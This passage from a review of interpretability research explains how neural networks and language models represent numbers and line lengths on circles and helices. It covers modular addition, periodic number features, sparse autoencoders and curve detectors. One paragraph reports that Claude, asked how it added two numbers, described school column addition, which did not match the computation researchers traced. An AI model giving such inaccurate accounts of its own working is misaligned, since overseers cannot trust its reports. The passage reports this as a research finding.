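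Almost every neuron in this model has one dominant frequency and a phase φᵢ, an offset that determines where on the circle it fires. All neurons with the same frequency share the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| from the averaging step. Apart from that factor and a sign that does not affect the result, neuron i computes

ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φᵢ))

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. It then adds a multiple of cos(wc + 2φᵢ) to the logit of each candidate c. Taken singly, such a neuron looks like a heuristic. It is active over half the circle and raises the scores of a broad set of answers, most of them wrong.

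Two regularities connect the neurons. The output phase is almost exactly twice the input phase, and the phases are spread roughly evenly around the circle. Yip and colleagues therefore treat each neuron as a thin rectangle under a curve. Its phase gives the rectangle's position, its weight gives the width Δᵢ, and the product of its activation and its output gives the height. Adding up the neurons then approximates the area under the curve:

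Σ Δᵢ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φᵢ)) cos(wc + 2φᵢ) ≈ ∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ

with φ running from −π to π. This integral has an exact value. Write θ for w(a + b)/2 + φ and D for w(a + b − c). The last cosine becomes cos(2θ − D), which equals cos 2θ cos D + sin 2θ sin D. The part with sin 2θ contributes nothing, because its values at θ and −θ cancel. ReLU removes the half of the circle where cos θ is negative, which leaves

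cos D × ∫ cos θ cos 2θ dθ, from −π/2 to π/2, = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

The result is the candidate score in Nanda and colleagues' account, and multiplying it by the shared factor gives the Pizza formula. The integral depends on a + b − c in this way only because of the rule that doubles the phase.

The formula replaces a list of separately described neurons and reduces the computation needed to check the explanation. Testing the MLP by brute force means running all 3,481 pairs of inputs through it. Yip and colleagues instead use the fact that the slope of the curve never exceeds 2, so at any point in a rectangle, the curve differs from the rectangle's height by at most twice the distance to φᵢ. They sum these differences and add a small allowance for output phases that are not exactly doubled, which gives an upper limit on the error. The limit holds for every a, b and c and depends only on the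 phases and weights, so it can be calculated in one pass through the neurons. For m evenly spaced neurons with equal weights, the main term is 2π²/m, so doubling the number of neurons would halve that term without lengthening the formula.

In the main model, the integral's actual error was 3 to 5 percent, but the guaranteed upper bounds were much weaker, at 48 to 70 percent. Any bound below 100 percent still gives some information. Errors in neighbouring rectangles partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues found no efficient way to account for this. They also split ReLU into x/2 and |x|/2, and the bounds cover only the |x|/2 part. The x/2 part is linear, so they could describe it compactly without an integral.

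The pattern held in many but not all of the 151 networks the researchers trained from different random starts. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same dominant frequency in its input and output. By the researchers' criterion, the phases were roughly evenly spaced in only 54 of those 100. Even so, the actual errors were below 10 percent for 82 percent of the frequencies.

The Pizza formula explained 86 percent of the variance in the main model's logits, compared with 98 percent for the Clock formula. Yip and colleagues traced the gap to a second, weaker component in most neurons, at twice the main frequency. This component adds to the correct answer's score when the two inputs are nearly opposite, where the Pizza method is weakest. This may help explain how networks that start from the same disc can end up with Clock-like logits.

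He et al. found the same doubled phases and even spread in networks without attention. They describe the result as a majority vote in which the errors of individual neurons cancel. Many unreliable neurons can therefore amount to a compact algorithm if one rule generates their parameters.

### Cosets and the search for a single account

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set with an operation that combines any two members, where combining with one member can be undone by combining with another. The rearrangements of five cards also form a group, in which combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) proposed that networks trained on any group's operation use a generalised version of the rotation method, in which they represent each member as a matrix and multiply the matrices.

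With the same set-up, *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) instead concluded that networks sort rearrangements of five and six objects into classes called cosets. One coset, for example, contains every rearrangement that moves the first object to third place. If the first input belongs to that coset and the second moves the third object to fifth place, the combined result must move the first object to fifth place. Several such facts together are enough to determine the result. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) argues that both accounts left much of the networks' structure unexplained, and combines them. Its explanation yielded performance guarantees for a large fraction of the networks it examined, but many of the others did not fit it.

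McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, return to cosets to explain how networks do modular addition. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, under which a number from 0 to 90 is determined by its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. For example, remainders of 3 and 10 mean the number is 10. The numbers that share a remainder form a coset, and the answer is the one number in both cosets. A prime modulus has no such factors, so McCracken and colleagues define an approximate coset as a set of numbers that lie close together on the circle for a given frequency. Neurons fire on these sets, and the sets for different frequencies overlap at the right answer.

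They also calculated how many frequencies this takes. If the frequencies are random and equally strong, then with probability at least ρ the right answer leads every other by more than a share δ of its own score, as long as the number of frequencies m satisfies

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For a modulus n of 113, six frequencies are enough for a lead of one tenth with 90 percent probability. Doubling the modulus raises the number required by less than one. The number of frequencies in the trained networks also grew with the logarithm of the modulus.

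This account covers plain MLPs and both of Zhong and colleagues' transformers, with one to four layers. It applies this widely because it doesn't specify how a network computes its features, so it can't by itself predict whether a particular network will struggle with opposite inputs. McCracken and colleagues also found, but can't explain, that networks with one hidden layer and fixed input codes learn about n/2 frequencies, while adding a layer or letting the network learn its input codes cuts this to a handful.

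### The same circuit in a larger task

In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) tested whether a network can reuse its addition circuit within a longer problem. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences such as "c = 1, f = 17, a = 42, f + 19 = ?", using twelve variables and addition modulo 59. About 30 percent of number pairs never appeared in training in any form, and certain variables never appeared in certain positions of the sum. The network solved 99.4 percent of problems with unseen pairs and 99.6 percent of problems with variables in unseen positions.

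The first attention layer attaches each variable's name to the number assigned to it. The second finds the numbers that belong in the sum and moves them to the equals sign, where the MLP adds them using Fourier features. The MLP receives nearly the same input whether the problem contains numbers or variables. When Exoo and colleagues isolated the addition circuit and fed it pairs of numbers directly, it added 99.94 percent of them correctly.

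The network learned to add plain numbers first and to look up variables later. For a long time it failed when the variable b came second in the sum, because attention did not fetch b's number, even though the addition circuit already worked. Naganna and colleagues' transfer experiments could not rule out this kind of error before the addition step in Llama 3. Exoo and colleagues base most of their analysis on a single training run, and they describe both the task and model as limited in complexity.

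### Why the result may not carry over to language models

Language models learn arithmetic under very different conditions from these small networks. Nanda and colleagues trained their network for 40,000 passes through nearly a third of all possible problems, and Yip and colleagues trained on 80 percent of theirs. Exoo and colleagues' network needed to train on about a quarter of all number pairs before it could solve the rest. These networks also didn't have to use their neurons for any other task. Nanda and colleagues caution that larger models use more circuits, and that even their small network took much manual work to analyse.

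The domain is also small. Column addition works on numbers of any length, but a network trained modulo 113 has no input for the number 200. Its algorithm covers only 12,769 problems, which would also fit in a lookup table.

Representing numbers as points on a circle also suits modular addition unusually well, because the answers repeat. Pretrained language models have periodic number features too, but in ordinary addition only part of the answer repeats. The last digit follows addition modulo 10, while the size of the sum keeps growing. A model that stored numbers only as angles with periods of 2, 5 and 10 could not tell 158 from 168.

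## Periodic number features behind the arithmetic neurons of large models

To add ordinary numbers, a model has to track their size as well as their last digit. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reported that language models encode both. In GPT-2 fine-tuned on addition, the MLP layers mainly approximated the size of the answer, using features with long periods. The attention layers mainly did modular addition, such as finding whether the answer is odd or even, using features with short periods. Later studies of larger models found neurons for odd and even sums in the MLPs, so the split between size and remainder has held up better than the split between types of layer.

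If Llama 3 8B has a code like this, a description of a few circles could replace a long list of separate rules for its heuristic neurons. A neuron that promotes results ending in 8 could be responding to one direction on a circle with period 10. One neuron labelled by Nikankin and colleagues fires when the second number is 5 to 25 above a multiple of 50, which looks like an arc of a circle with period 50.

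### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models solved 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 percent of them, respectively. GPT-J and Pythia did far worse in Nikankin and colleagues' experiments, which used bare prompts and numbers up to 300. Kantamneni and Tegmark put a short instruction before each sum and found that it raised accuracy considerably.

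They proposed that the residual stream at a number's token has the form

h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), …, cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

The list in brackets contains the number itself and a cosine and sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, nine values in all. The matrix C, which they fitted by regression, turns these into a full vector. A circle combined with a straight line gives a helix, so they call the version with four circles a generalised helix.

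To see how such a code could produce the heuristics, suppose that the model scores each candidate by the cosine of its distance from the right answer, with equal weight for each period:

| Distance from right answer | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| 5 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
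| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |

The first three periods together work like a rule for the last digit, and period 100 like a rule for the approximate range. The right answer scores clearly higher than its neighbours, but only slightly higher than numbers that are 10 away.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix with activation patching. They ran GPT-J on one sum, replaced the vector at the first number's token with the fitted vector for a different number, and measured how much the logit of the new sum's answer rose. At the best layer for each method, the rise was as follows:

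| Vector inserted | Rise in logit |
|--|--|
| The model's actual vector for the new number | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| The four circles without the straight line | 6.83 |
| Nine-dimensional statistical summary of the actual vectors | 6.13 |
| Ninth-degree polynomial | 3.09 |

A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula doesn't fit arbitrary data. A helix fitted to 80 percent of the numbers also worked on the remaining 20 percent. Deleting the helix's dimensions from the residual stream reduced performance about as much as deleting the whole vector. This is better evidence than a probe could give, because the model computed with the fitted vectors.

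The helix was less successful in other tasks. It did well when GPT-J subtracted 23, with a rise of 7.05 compared with 7.45 for the actual vector. But it did worse than the nine-dimensional summary for multiplication by 1.5 and division by 5, so the number vectors must contain useful structure that the helix leaves out.

Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that addition uses a version of the Clock method found in small transformers. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the two helices to the final position. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into logits. At some layers, the nine values of the sum's helix reproduced the effect of the final position's activity better than a 27-dimensional summary of that activity did.

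The researchers also studied 4,587 neurons, about 1 percent of GPT-J's total, that could solve 80 percent of the prompts with all other neurons held at their average activity. They fitted each neuron's input with cosines of a, b and a + b at the four periods, plus linear terms. One neuron tracked whether the sum was odd or even, another combined periods 5 and 10, and another had an input that grew with both numbers. Replacing the real inputs of these neurons with the fitted ones preserved roughly 75 percent of their performance.

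This formula describes many neurons in the same terms, but it isn't yet a short explanation, because it has 27 adjustable constants per neuron, or about 124,000 in all, for only 10,000 sums. In the small network that Yip and colleagues studied, simple regularities connected the constants of different neurons, so one integral could describe them all. Kantamneni and Tegmark report no such regularities in GPT-J.

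Kantamneni and Tegmark also could not isolate the middle step of the procedure, the calculation that turns the angles of a and b into the angle of a + b. Their experiments support a helix for each input and a helix for the sum, but a model could compute the sum's helix from the input helices in other ways, as the Pizza method shows. The sum's helix had a weaker effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that Llama uses a modified algorithm, possibly because its MLP neurons multiply two quantities.

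Circles have an advantage over a number line for addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line almost perfectly to GPT-J's number vectors (R² of 0.997), then added numbers by adding their positions on it. This gave the right answer for fewer than 20 percent of sums below 100, compared with more than 80 percent for GPT-J. Neighbouring numbers are so close together on the line that a small error changes the answer, but they are well apart on a circle with a short period.

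### Why different models use the same periods

*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou et al., 2026) found peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) of every pretrained system it examined, including transformers, other kinds of language model and older word embeddings. The same peaks appeared in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often. Since a count can't do arithmetic, the peaks alone are no evidence of an arithmetic mechanism, let alone one that the models share.

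A stricter test is to train a linear probe to find a number's remainder from its embedding. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the probe scored 96 for division by 2 and 85 for division by 10 on a transformer with about 300 million parameters. On an LSTM, an older type of network, trained on the same text, the probe did no better than chance, although the LSTM's peak at period 10 was larger than the transformer's.

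Fu and colleagues proved that power at a given period is necessary but not sufficient for such a probe to work. Their counterexample writes each number as n = r + mT, where T is the period, r is the remainder and m is the number of complete periods, and places n at the point Ar + Bm on a line, for constants A and B. The power at period T depends on A, which sets the distance between numbers with different remainders, but not on B, which sets the distance between numbers that share a remainder. If B is large and there are enough numbers, the groups that share a remainder are so interleaved that no linear classifier can do much better than chance, however strong the peak at period T. This weakens any argument that relies only on a model's spectrum, but it does not affect the patching experiments on the helix, which measured changes in the model's answers.

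Fu and colleagues then altered the training text to find out where the usable code comes from. The transformer's score for the last digit changed as follows, while the peaks remained in every case:

| Training text | Score for last digit |
|--|--|
| Original | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers in each sequence | 77.2 |
| At most one number in each sequence | 45.0 |
| Number sequences swapped between texts | 28.8 |
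| Every number replaced at random, with the same overall frequencies | Chance |

The model therefore learns the code partly from the words around a number and partly from other numbers nearby. Its architecture matters too. The LSTM also learned usable remainders once the researchers added residual connections, which let each layer add to a running state as in a transformer. The peaks and the probe scores rose smoothly during training, without a jump like the one in grokking. Nikankin and colleagues likewise saw the heuristic neurons of Pythia-6.9B appear gradually.

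A model can also learn the periodic code from addition problems alone, depending on how the numbers are split into tokens. When numbers of up to nine digits were split into three-digit tokens, each output token was a sum modulo 1,000 with a possible carry, and every training run produced nearly perfect scores for remainders on division by 2, 5 and 10. When each number and answer fitted in one token, the results varied between runs and the scores stayed near chance. Most studies of Llama 3 use short prompts of this single-token kind, so the sums themselves do not require a periodic code, but Llama can acquire one from the rest of its training and reuse it.

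The numeral system determines the periods of the number features. Models that learned addition in base 15 had usable codes for remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15. In the models trained on ordinary text, scores for remainders after division by 3, 7 and 9 stayed near chance. The shared numeral system explains why different models have similar number codes, but two models with the same code may still compute sums in different ways.

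### Six months after August

Feucht and colleagues showed that Llama 3.1 8B finds the month six months after August by treating August as 8, computing 8 + 6 = 14 and converting 14 to February. Earlier research had found that the model represents the months on a circle, which would suit this task because going halfway round from August also leads to February.

They first searched the residual stream at the final position for small sets of directions that carry one quantity, such as the starting month. They trained each set so that swapping its contents between two prompts changed the answer as if only that quantity had changed. Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could swap either the starting month or the number of months to add. Just after it, swapping the starting month mostly failed, while swapping the result worked. The results were similar for weekdays, hours and plain addition, which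 suggests that layer 18 combines the inputs.

The researchers then transferred activity between tasks. Activity from "6 + 8 =" made the model answer a question about months with February. Across months, weekdays and hours, such transfers worked at least 40 percent of the time, and for months they worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly. In the other direction, activity from a question about months made an addition prompt produce the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60 percent of cases, and never a month. Month questions with sums of 9 and 21 both have the answer September, but their activity produced different numbers in the addition prompt, so the model had not yet reduced the sums to a month. The researchers could not reliably find a 12-month circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25.

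The two-step method also helps explain the model's mistakes. For additions of up to 24 months, the model answered every question correctly when the sum was at most 12, but only 55 percent of those that continued into another year. When Feucht and colleagues transferred activity from wrongly answered questions, such as twenty months after October, the correct sum appeared in 63 percent of cases. This means that in many of its failures the model adds correctly but converts the sum to the wrong month. Feucht and colleagues did not determine how it makes that conversion.

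### Twenty-eight neurons with six periods

To find the neurons responsible, Feucht and colleagues compared each output vector in layer 18 with the directions that carry the result of an addition. They kept the 28 neurons whose vectors overlapped with these directions by more than 0.4, a threshold they chose by eye. That is about 0.2 percent of the layer's MLP neurons. The table shows what happened when they set either these neurons or all the others in the layer to zero, with months, weekdays and hours limited to additions of up to one full cycle:

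| Task | Normal | 28 neurons off | All other neurons in layer 18's MLP off |
|--|--|--|--|
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% |

All other layers kept working in these tests, so the 28 neurons can do most of layer 18's share of the task but not the whole addition. With only these neurons left in the layer, most of the extra errors in plain addition involved two large numbers. Feucht and colleagues suspect they missed some neurons with long periods.

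The neurons form clusters whose activity repeats every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 steps as the sum increases. Each neuron adds a fixed direction, scaled by its activation, to the plane of the residual stream that encodes its cluster's period. Together, the neurons in a cluster point roughly to the angle of the sum in that plane. For "four hours after 18:00", the period-5 neurons together point to 2, because the sum, 22, leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. The neurons with periods 50 and 100 were almost inactive on this prompt. The other clusters can't distinguish 22 from 2 or 42, so some other part of the model must.

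Neurons in Llama's MLPs have two inputs, a "gate" and an "up" value, which the layer multiplies. In a split neuron, the gate responds mainly to one of the numbers and the up value to the other. In questions about time, the gate of one period-5 neuron is active when the hour is divisible by 5, and its up value is active when the number of hours to add is 1, 6, 11 and so on. The product is large only when both are active, and the sum then leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. In a mixed neuron, both values respond to both numbers.

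The trigonometric identities of the Clock method require products of a function of a and a function of b, so split neurons could carry out the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark were unable to isolate in GPT-J. Feucht and colleagues only hypothesize that splitting helps the model combine the inputs by multiplication. About 17 of the 28 neurons were split in the hours task, but all 28 were mixed in plain addition. In plain addition, the researchers also had trouble separating the two inputs before layer 18, and only about 62 to 64 percent of their swaps succeeded.

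One of the two neurons with period 2 fires when an even and an odd number give an odd sum, and the other fires when two even numbers give an even sum. They push the residual stream in opposite directions. When Feucht and colleagues switched off only these two, probability moved from the correct month to neighbouring months, whose numbers have the wrong parity. The pair therefore refines an approximate answer from other neurons. Even here, though, a periodic formula does not fully describe a single neuron, because a cosine with period 2 treats odd + odd the same as even + even, while the second neuron fires only for even + even.

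Weekdays fit less neatly. Transfers between weekdays and addition made the most sense with Monday as 5, while adjusting the periodic features directly worked best with Saturday as 0. The two numberings are compatible because Saturday is 10 when Monday is 5, and 0 and 10 have the same position on circles with periods 2, 5 and 10. Feucht and colleagues do not claim to understand why the model would number the days this way.

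### Approximate size and last digit in Claude

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) found a similar division of work in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path adds approximate values, such as a number near 40 and a number near 60, and arrives at roughly 92. Another path uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

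In column addition, carrying a one makes the answer 95 instead of 85. These paths have no carrying step. The approximate sum determines which answer is produced, so it has to be accurate to within about 5. The last-digit path resembles an entry in a table of single-digit sums. Column addition also uses this table, which needs only 100 entries.

When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the one and then adding the tens, as taught in school. This does not match the computation they traced. Claude's training text contains many explanations of column addition, and the model can produce one without using that method itself. A model's account of its own arithmetic is therefore poor evidence of how it calculates. The tracing is also limited, because the researchers replaced parts of the model with a more readable substitute that may leave out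 some of the original computation.

### A shared code or separate rules

Claude's two paths, one for the approximate sum and one for the last digit, fit either reading of the arithmetic neurons. They could come from long and short periods in one number code, or from separate range and modulo rules. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use Fourier features but call this "only a partial view". They argue that many other features contribute to the answer, along with heuristics that rely on the Fourier features. They were commenting on Zhou and colleagues' work, not on the helix.

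A heuristic and a periodic code can describe the same neuron. The label "result ends in 8" specifies when the neuron fires, and the code specifies how it relates to the neurons for 7 and 9. The main question is whether the full list of labels can be derived from the positions of numbers on a few circles.

A shared code explains why the same neurons work for numbers, months and hours, and why transferring a result of 14 sometimes produces 114. It also fits Du and colleagues' finding that changing a final 0 to 9 or 2 is easier than changing it to 5. In the table of cosine scores, numbers 10 away from the right answer have the scores closest to its own, and most of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers are off by exactly 10. Separate rules could produce any of these patterns, but we would have no reason to expect them to.

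Other observations fit separate rules better. Several of the rules that Nikankin and colleagues found do not obviously fit a base-10 code, including divisibility by 13, identical operands and the multi-result rules in division. The helix's weaker results in multiplication and division also suggest separate rules. The case for a compact description is therefore much stronger for addition than for the other operations.

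Researchers could separate the two readings by splitting the activity of each labelled neuron in Llama into a part that a shared periodic formula predicts and a remainder. They could fit the formula on some sums, then run the model on others with only the periodic part or only the remainder. The list of rules could be shortened if the periodic part preserved nearly all of the accuracy and its constants followed a simple pattern from neuron to neuron, but the explanation would still need separate rules if much of the accuracy depended on the remainder. Kantamneni and Tegmark came close to this test when they replaced neuron inputs in GPT-J, which lost about a quarter of the performance. That loss doesn't show which reading is right, because their formula left out the periods of 20 and 50 that Feucht and colleagues later found in Llama.

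Another test would rotate the angles that encode one input, so that a 6 becomes a 7, and check whether the answer rises by one on every prompt. With a shared code, all the neurons for the last digit should shift together, whereas with separate rules they should respond unevenly. Feucht and colleagues tried something similar on the output of layer 18 by setting its periodic features to the values for a chosen sum. On average, the model's answers moved to the intended sum, but only after the researchers made the features ten times as strong as normal. The intervention worked for most target months on "seven months after January" and largely failed on "three months after January".

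## Families of narrow features that sample a continuous quantity

A model's representation of one continuous quantity can look like a long list of separate rules. Suppose a model encodes the length of a line of text as a position on a curve. One feature may then fire for lines of about 45 characters, another for lines of about 55, and so on. Each feature looks like a range heuristic, but anyone who knows the curve could derive the whole list from it.

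A feature here is a direction in a model's activity that represents something recognisable, and it need not match a single neuron. A feature manifold is a curve or surface along which the activity moves as a continuous quantity changes, such as the number helix. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found others in Llama 3.1 8B for weekdays, ages, temperatures and colours. When they moved the activity gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the probabilities of the model's answers also changed gradually.

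### How a sparse dictionary divides a curve

Researchers often look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activity from a few entries of a large dictionary. Leaving out constant terms, it turns an activity vector x into

z = ReLU(Wx), and rebuilds it as x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_N d_N

Each entry has a fixed direction d, and z is how strongly it fires on this input. Training minimises

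‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_N)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises activity, which keeps most entries at zero.

This penalty rewards cutting a curve into pieces. Take a quantity that the model encodes as an angle θ on a circle of radius 1, and place n entries around the circle at equal distances of δ = 360°/n. Two neighbouring entries are enough to rebuild any point between them. The entry at angle φ then has the tuning curve

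z(θ) = sin(δ − |θ − φ|) / sin δ

when θ is within δ of φ, and is zero everywhere else. With twelve entries, each fires on a stretch of 60 degrees. Halfway between two of them, both fire at 0.52, for a total of 1.04. The total at the halfway point would be 1.41 with four entries and 1.01 with 24. More entries therefore lower the penalty slightly, although the model still encodes only one angle.

Real autoencoders only approximate these tuning curves, but they divide circles in the same way. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained autoencoders on points from a circle, varying the number of entries. The loss kept falling until the autoencoders had dozens of entries.

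A family like this has a short description. In a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, listing the directions of twelve entries separately takes 49,152 numbers. The same directions can be computed from the formula, the value of n, and two vectors that span the plane of the circle, which take 8,192 numbers. This description would be no longer for 120 entries.

When a dictionary uses more entries for finer slices of a common curve, it has fewer left for rarer features. To see how serious this could be, Michaud and colleagues assumed that the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and that n entries reduce the loss on a feature to n^−β. If β is smaller than α, the number of features that a dictionary of N entries finds grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, a dictionary ten times as large finds only about 6.3 times as many features. In one simulation,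 a single very common curve took up so many of the dictionary's 100 million entries that it found only 3 million features.

The researchers do not know whether real autoencoders behave this way. When they trained autoencoders on synthetic shapes whose points also varied in distance from the centre, the loss levelled off early. Even so, the number of narrow features in a dictionary depends partly on the tool used to find them, so it can't be used to count the model's own rules.

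### Curve detectors as rotated copies

Neurons, which are parts of the network itself, can also divide up a continuous quantity. *Curve Detectors* describes ten neurons in one layer of the image network InceptionV1 that respond to curves. Each has a preferred orientation and fires less as the curve turns away from it, and as one neuron stops firing, the next one starts.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, express this regularity as

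f(g · x) = g · f(x)

where x is the image, f gives the activity of the neurons and g is a rotation. Turning the image has the same effect as passing each neuron's activity along to the neuron for the new orientation. The weights have a matching symmetry. If T is a rotation that takes one curve neuron to another, the weight from neuron a to neuron b is about the same as the weight from T(a) to T(b). One template and a list of angles can therefore stand in for ten separate descriptions.

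*Curve Circuits* (2021) tests that shorter description directly by replacing these neurons with hand-built ones, which respond much like the originals across a range of curve sizes and orientations. A researcher could fit a formula to the responses of ten neurons without knowing how the network produces them, but building working replacements also requires an account of the weights.

The symmetry is only approximate. The ten neurons leave two large gaps in the range of orientations, partly because the network also has neurons for double curves. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders reveal curve features that the neuron family lacks. The neurons are also less regular than their smooth tuning curves suggest, since tiny changes to a drawn curve can change their activity dramatically.

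### How Claude keeps track of line length

The most detailed study of such a family in a language model is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to end a line in text with a fixed maximum width. The model receives tokens without character counts and has to infer the width from earlier lines. In one example, the width is 50 characters and the current line has reached 42 with the words "also called". Adding "tin" would bring the line to 46 characters, which fits, but adding "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model would have to break the line first.

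The researchers removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and put them back at widths between 15 and 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks with high probability. In a dictionary of 10 million features, the researchers found ten that track the number of characters since the last break. One fires from about 35 to 55 characters and another from 45 to 65. Features for higher counts cover wider ranges.

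Gurnee and colleagues looked for a curve behind these features by averaging the model's activity after its early layers for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 percent of their variance. Rebuilding the averages from the ten features alone gave nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near each feature's direction. Dictionaries of three different sizes contained very similar features for the count, so in this case larger dictionaries did not keep dividing the curve among more and narrower features.

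However, a formula for the whole family needs the line width as well as the character count. Three features fire over roughly the same range, from about 20 to 45 characters, but one does so at every line width, another responds more to wide lines, and the third responds more to lines close to their limit.

The model represents the count along a curve in six dimensions. A simple linear probe would have missed this curve, because linear regression predicts the count almost perfectly from the model's activity (R² of 0.985). Placing 150 positions on a straight line would require either very large activity or very small gaps between neighbouring counts. On the curve, neighbouring counts can be further apart while the activity stays about the same size.

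### Comparing two positions by rotation

The curve also lets the model compare the current count with the line width. Each line-break token carries information about the width of the line before it. An attention head scores that token by computing one vector from the current token and another from the line break, then taking their dot product. If both quantities lay on a single circle, a head that rotates one of them by a fixed amount would give the score

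cos(w(i + ε − k))

where i is the current count, k is the width and ε is the offset. The score is highest when the line is ε characters short of its limit, whatever that limit is. With two positions on a straight line, the product would keep growing with i and k and would have no peak near the boundary.

The curve is more complicated than a circle, but Gurnee and colleagues found heads that rotate it in this way. Before the head's weights act, the cosine similarity between the vectors for count and width is at most about 0.25, and it is highest when the two are equal. After the weights act, the similarity is close to 1 for counts slightly below the width. A random head in the same layer shows almost no such pattern. One rotation replaces a long table of rules such as "if the width is 50 and the count is 45, the line is nearly full".

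A single head can give similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so the model combines several heads with different offsets, and their sum separates all the values in the relevant range. Later layers encode the remaining characters and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so one flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary identified line breaks with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

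Five important heads in the first layer roughly estimate the character count from the number of tokens since the last break, at about four characters per token, and correct for unusually long or short tokens. One head adds a fixed estimate of about 40 characters once the last break is too far back for it to attend to. Together the five heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97. This heuristic ensemble outputs a position on a curve, so a model can represent a quantity compactly and still compute it from many approximate rules.

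### Moving the count and disrupting it

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses the curve by removing the dimensions that carry the count at one early layer. The loss rose sharply when the next token was a line break and changed little otherwise. In the "aluminum" example, they also replaced the activity representing the count with the average activity measured for other counts. Changing only the curve's six dimensions changed whether the model broke the line. Because the swaps used measured averages, they show that the model depends on the activity's position in those six dimensions, but not that it follows a particular formula.

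The mechanism can also miscount. Some of the heads that attend to the previous line break also respond to "@@", a marker used in listings of code changes. When the researchers inserted this marker into the example without changing the length of the line, those heads attended to it and the model no longer favoured a line break. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect, and the few that had a large effect were mostly code symbols or separators.

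The procedure can miscount in this way because the heads that supply the count rely on cues that are usually, but not always, right. It is therefore not a compact algorithm, but it is not purely a heuristic ensemble either, since its central comparison has a short general description.

### How much the ideal curve explains

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) measured how closely a model's representations follow an ideal curve. At layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B, the character count lies roughly on a helix in three dimensions, and an ideal helix explained 69 percent of the variance among individual tokens. Removing those three dimensions made the model much worse at placing line breaks, while removing three random dimensions had little or no effect.

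The researchers then trained small adjustments to the model's weights in two ways. One used correct line breaks, as in ordinary training. The other only pushed the activity towards an ideal helix, without scoring the model's predictions.

| Model | Average error in characters | Fit to ideal helix (R²) |
|--|--|--|
| Original | 13.5 | 0.69 |
| Trained on line breaks | 4.6 | 0.73 |
| Trained on the helix only | 7.3 | 0.93 |

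Training on the helix alone removed almost half of the error, which is good evidence that the helix is connected to the model's predictions. This doesn't show that the original model makes mistakes because its helix is irregular. When Todd and colleagues copied the improved helix from either trained model into the original, the error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9 characters. The model trained on line breaks made the fewest errors, even though its helix was barely better than the original's.

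The same pattern appeared in questions about months. Training only the periodic number features raised accuracy from 36.3 to 73.3 percent, slightly above the 71.9 percent from ordinary training. Copying just those features into the original model gave 37.3 percent. Copying the 16 directions in which the trained and original models differed most reproduced most of the improvement. The training had changed useful activity outside the features it targeted, so a formula for the curve leaves out much of what determines the model's accuracy.

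### Looking for families without a known parameter

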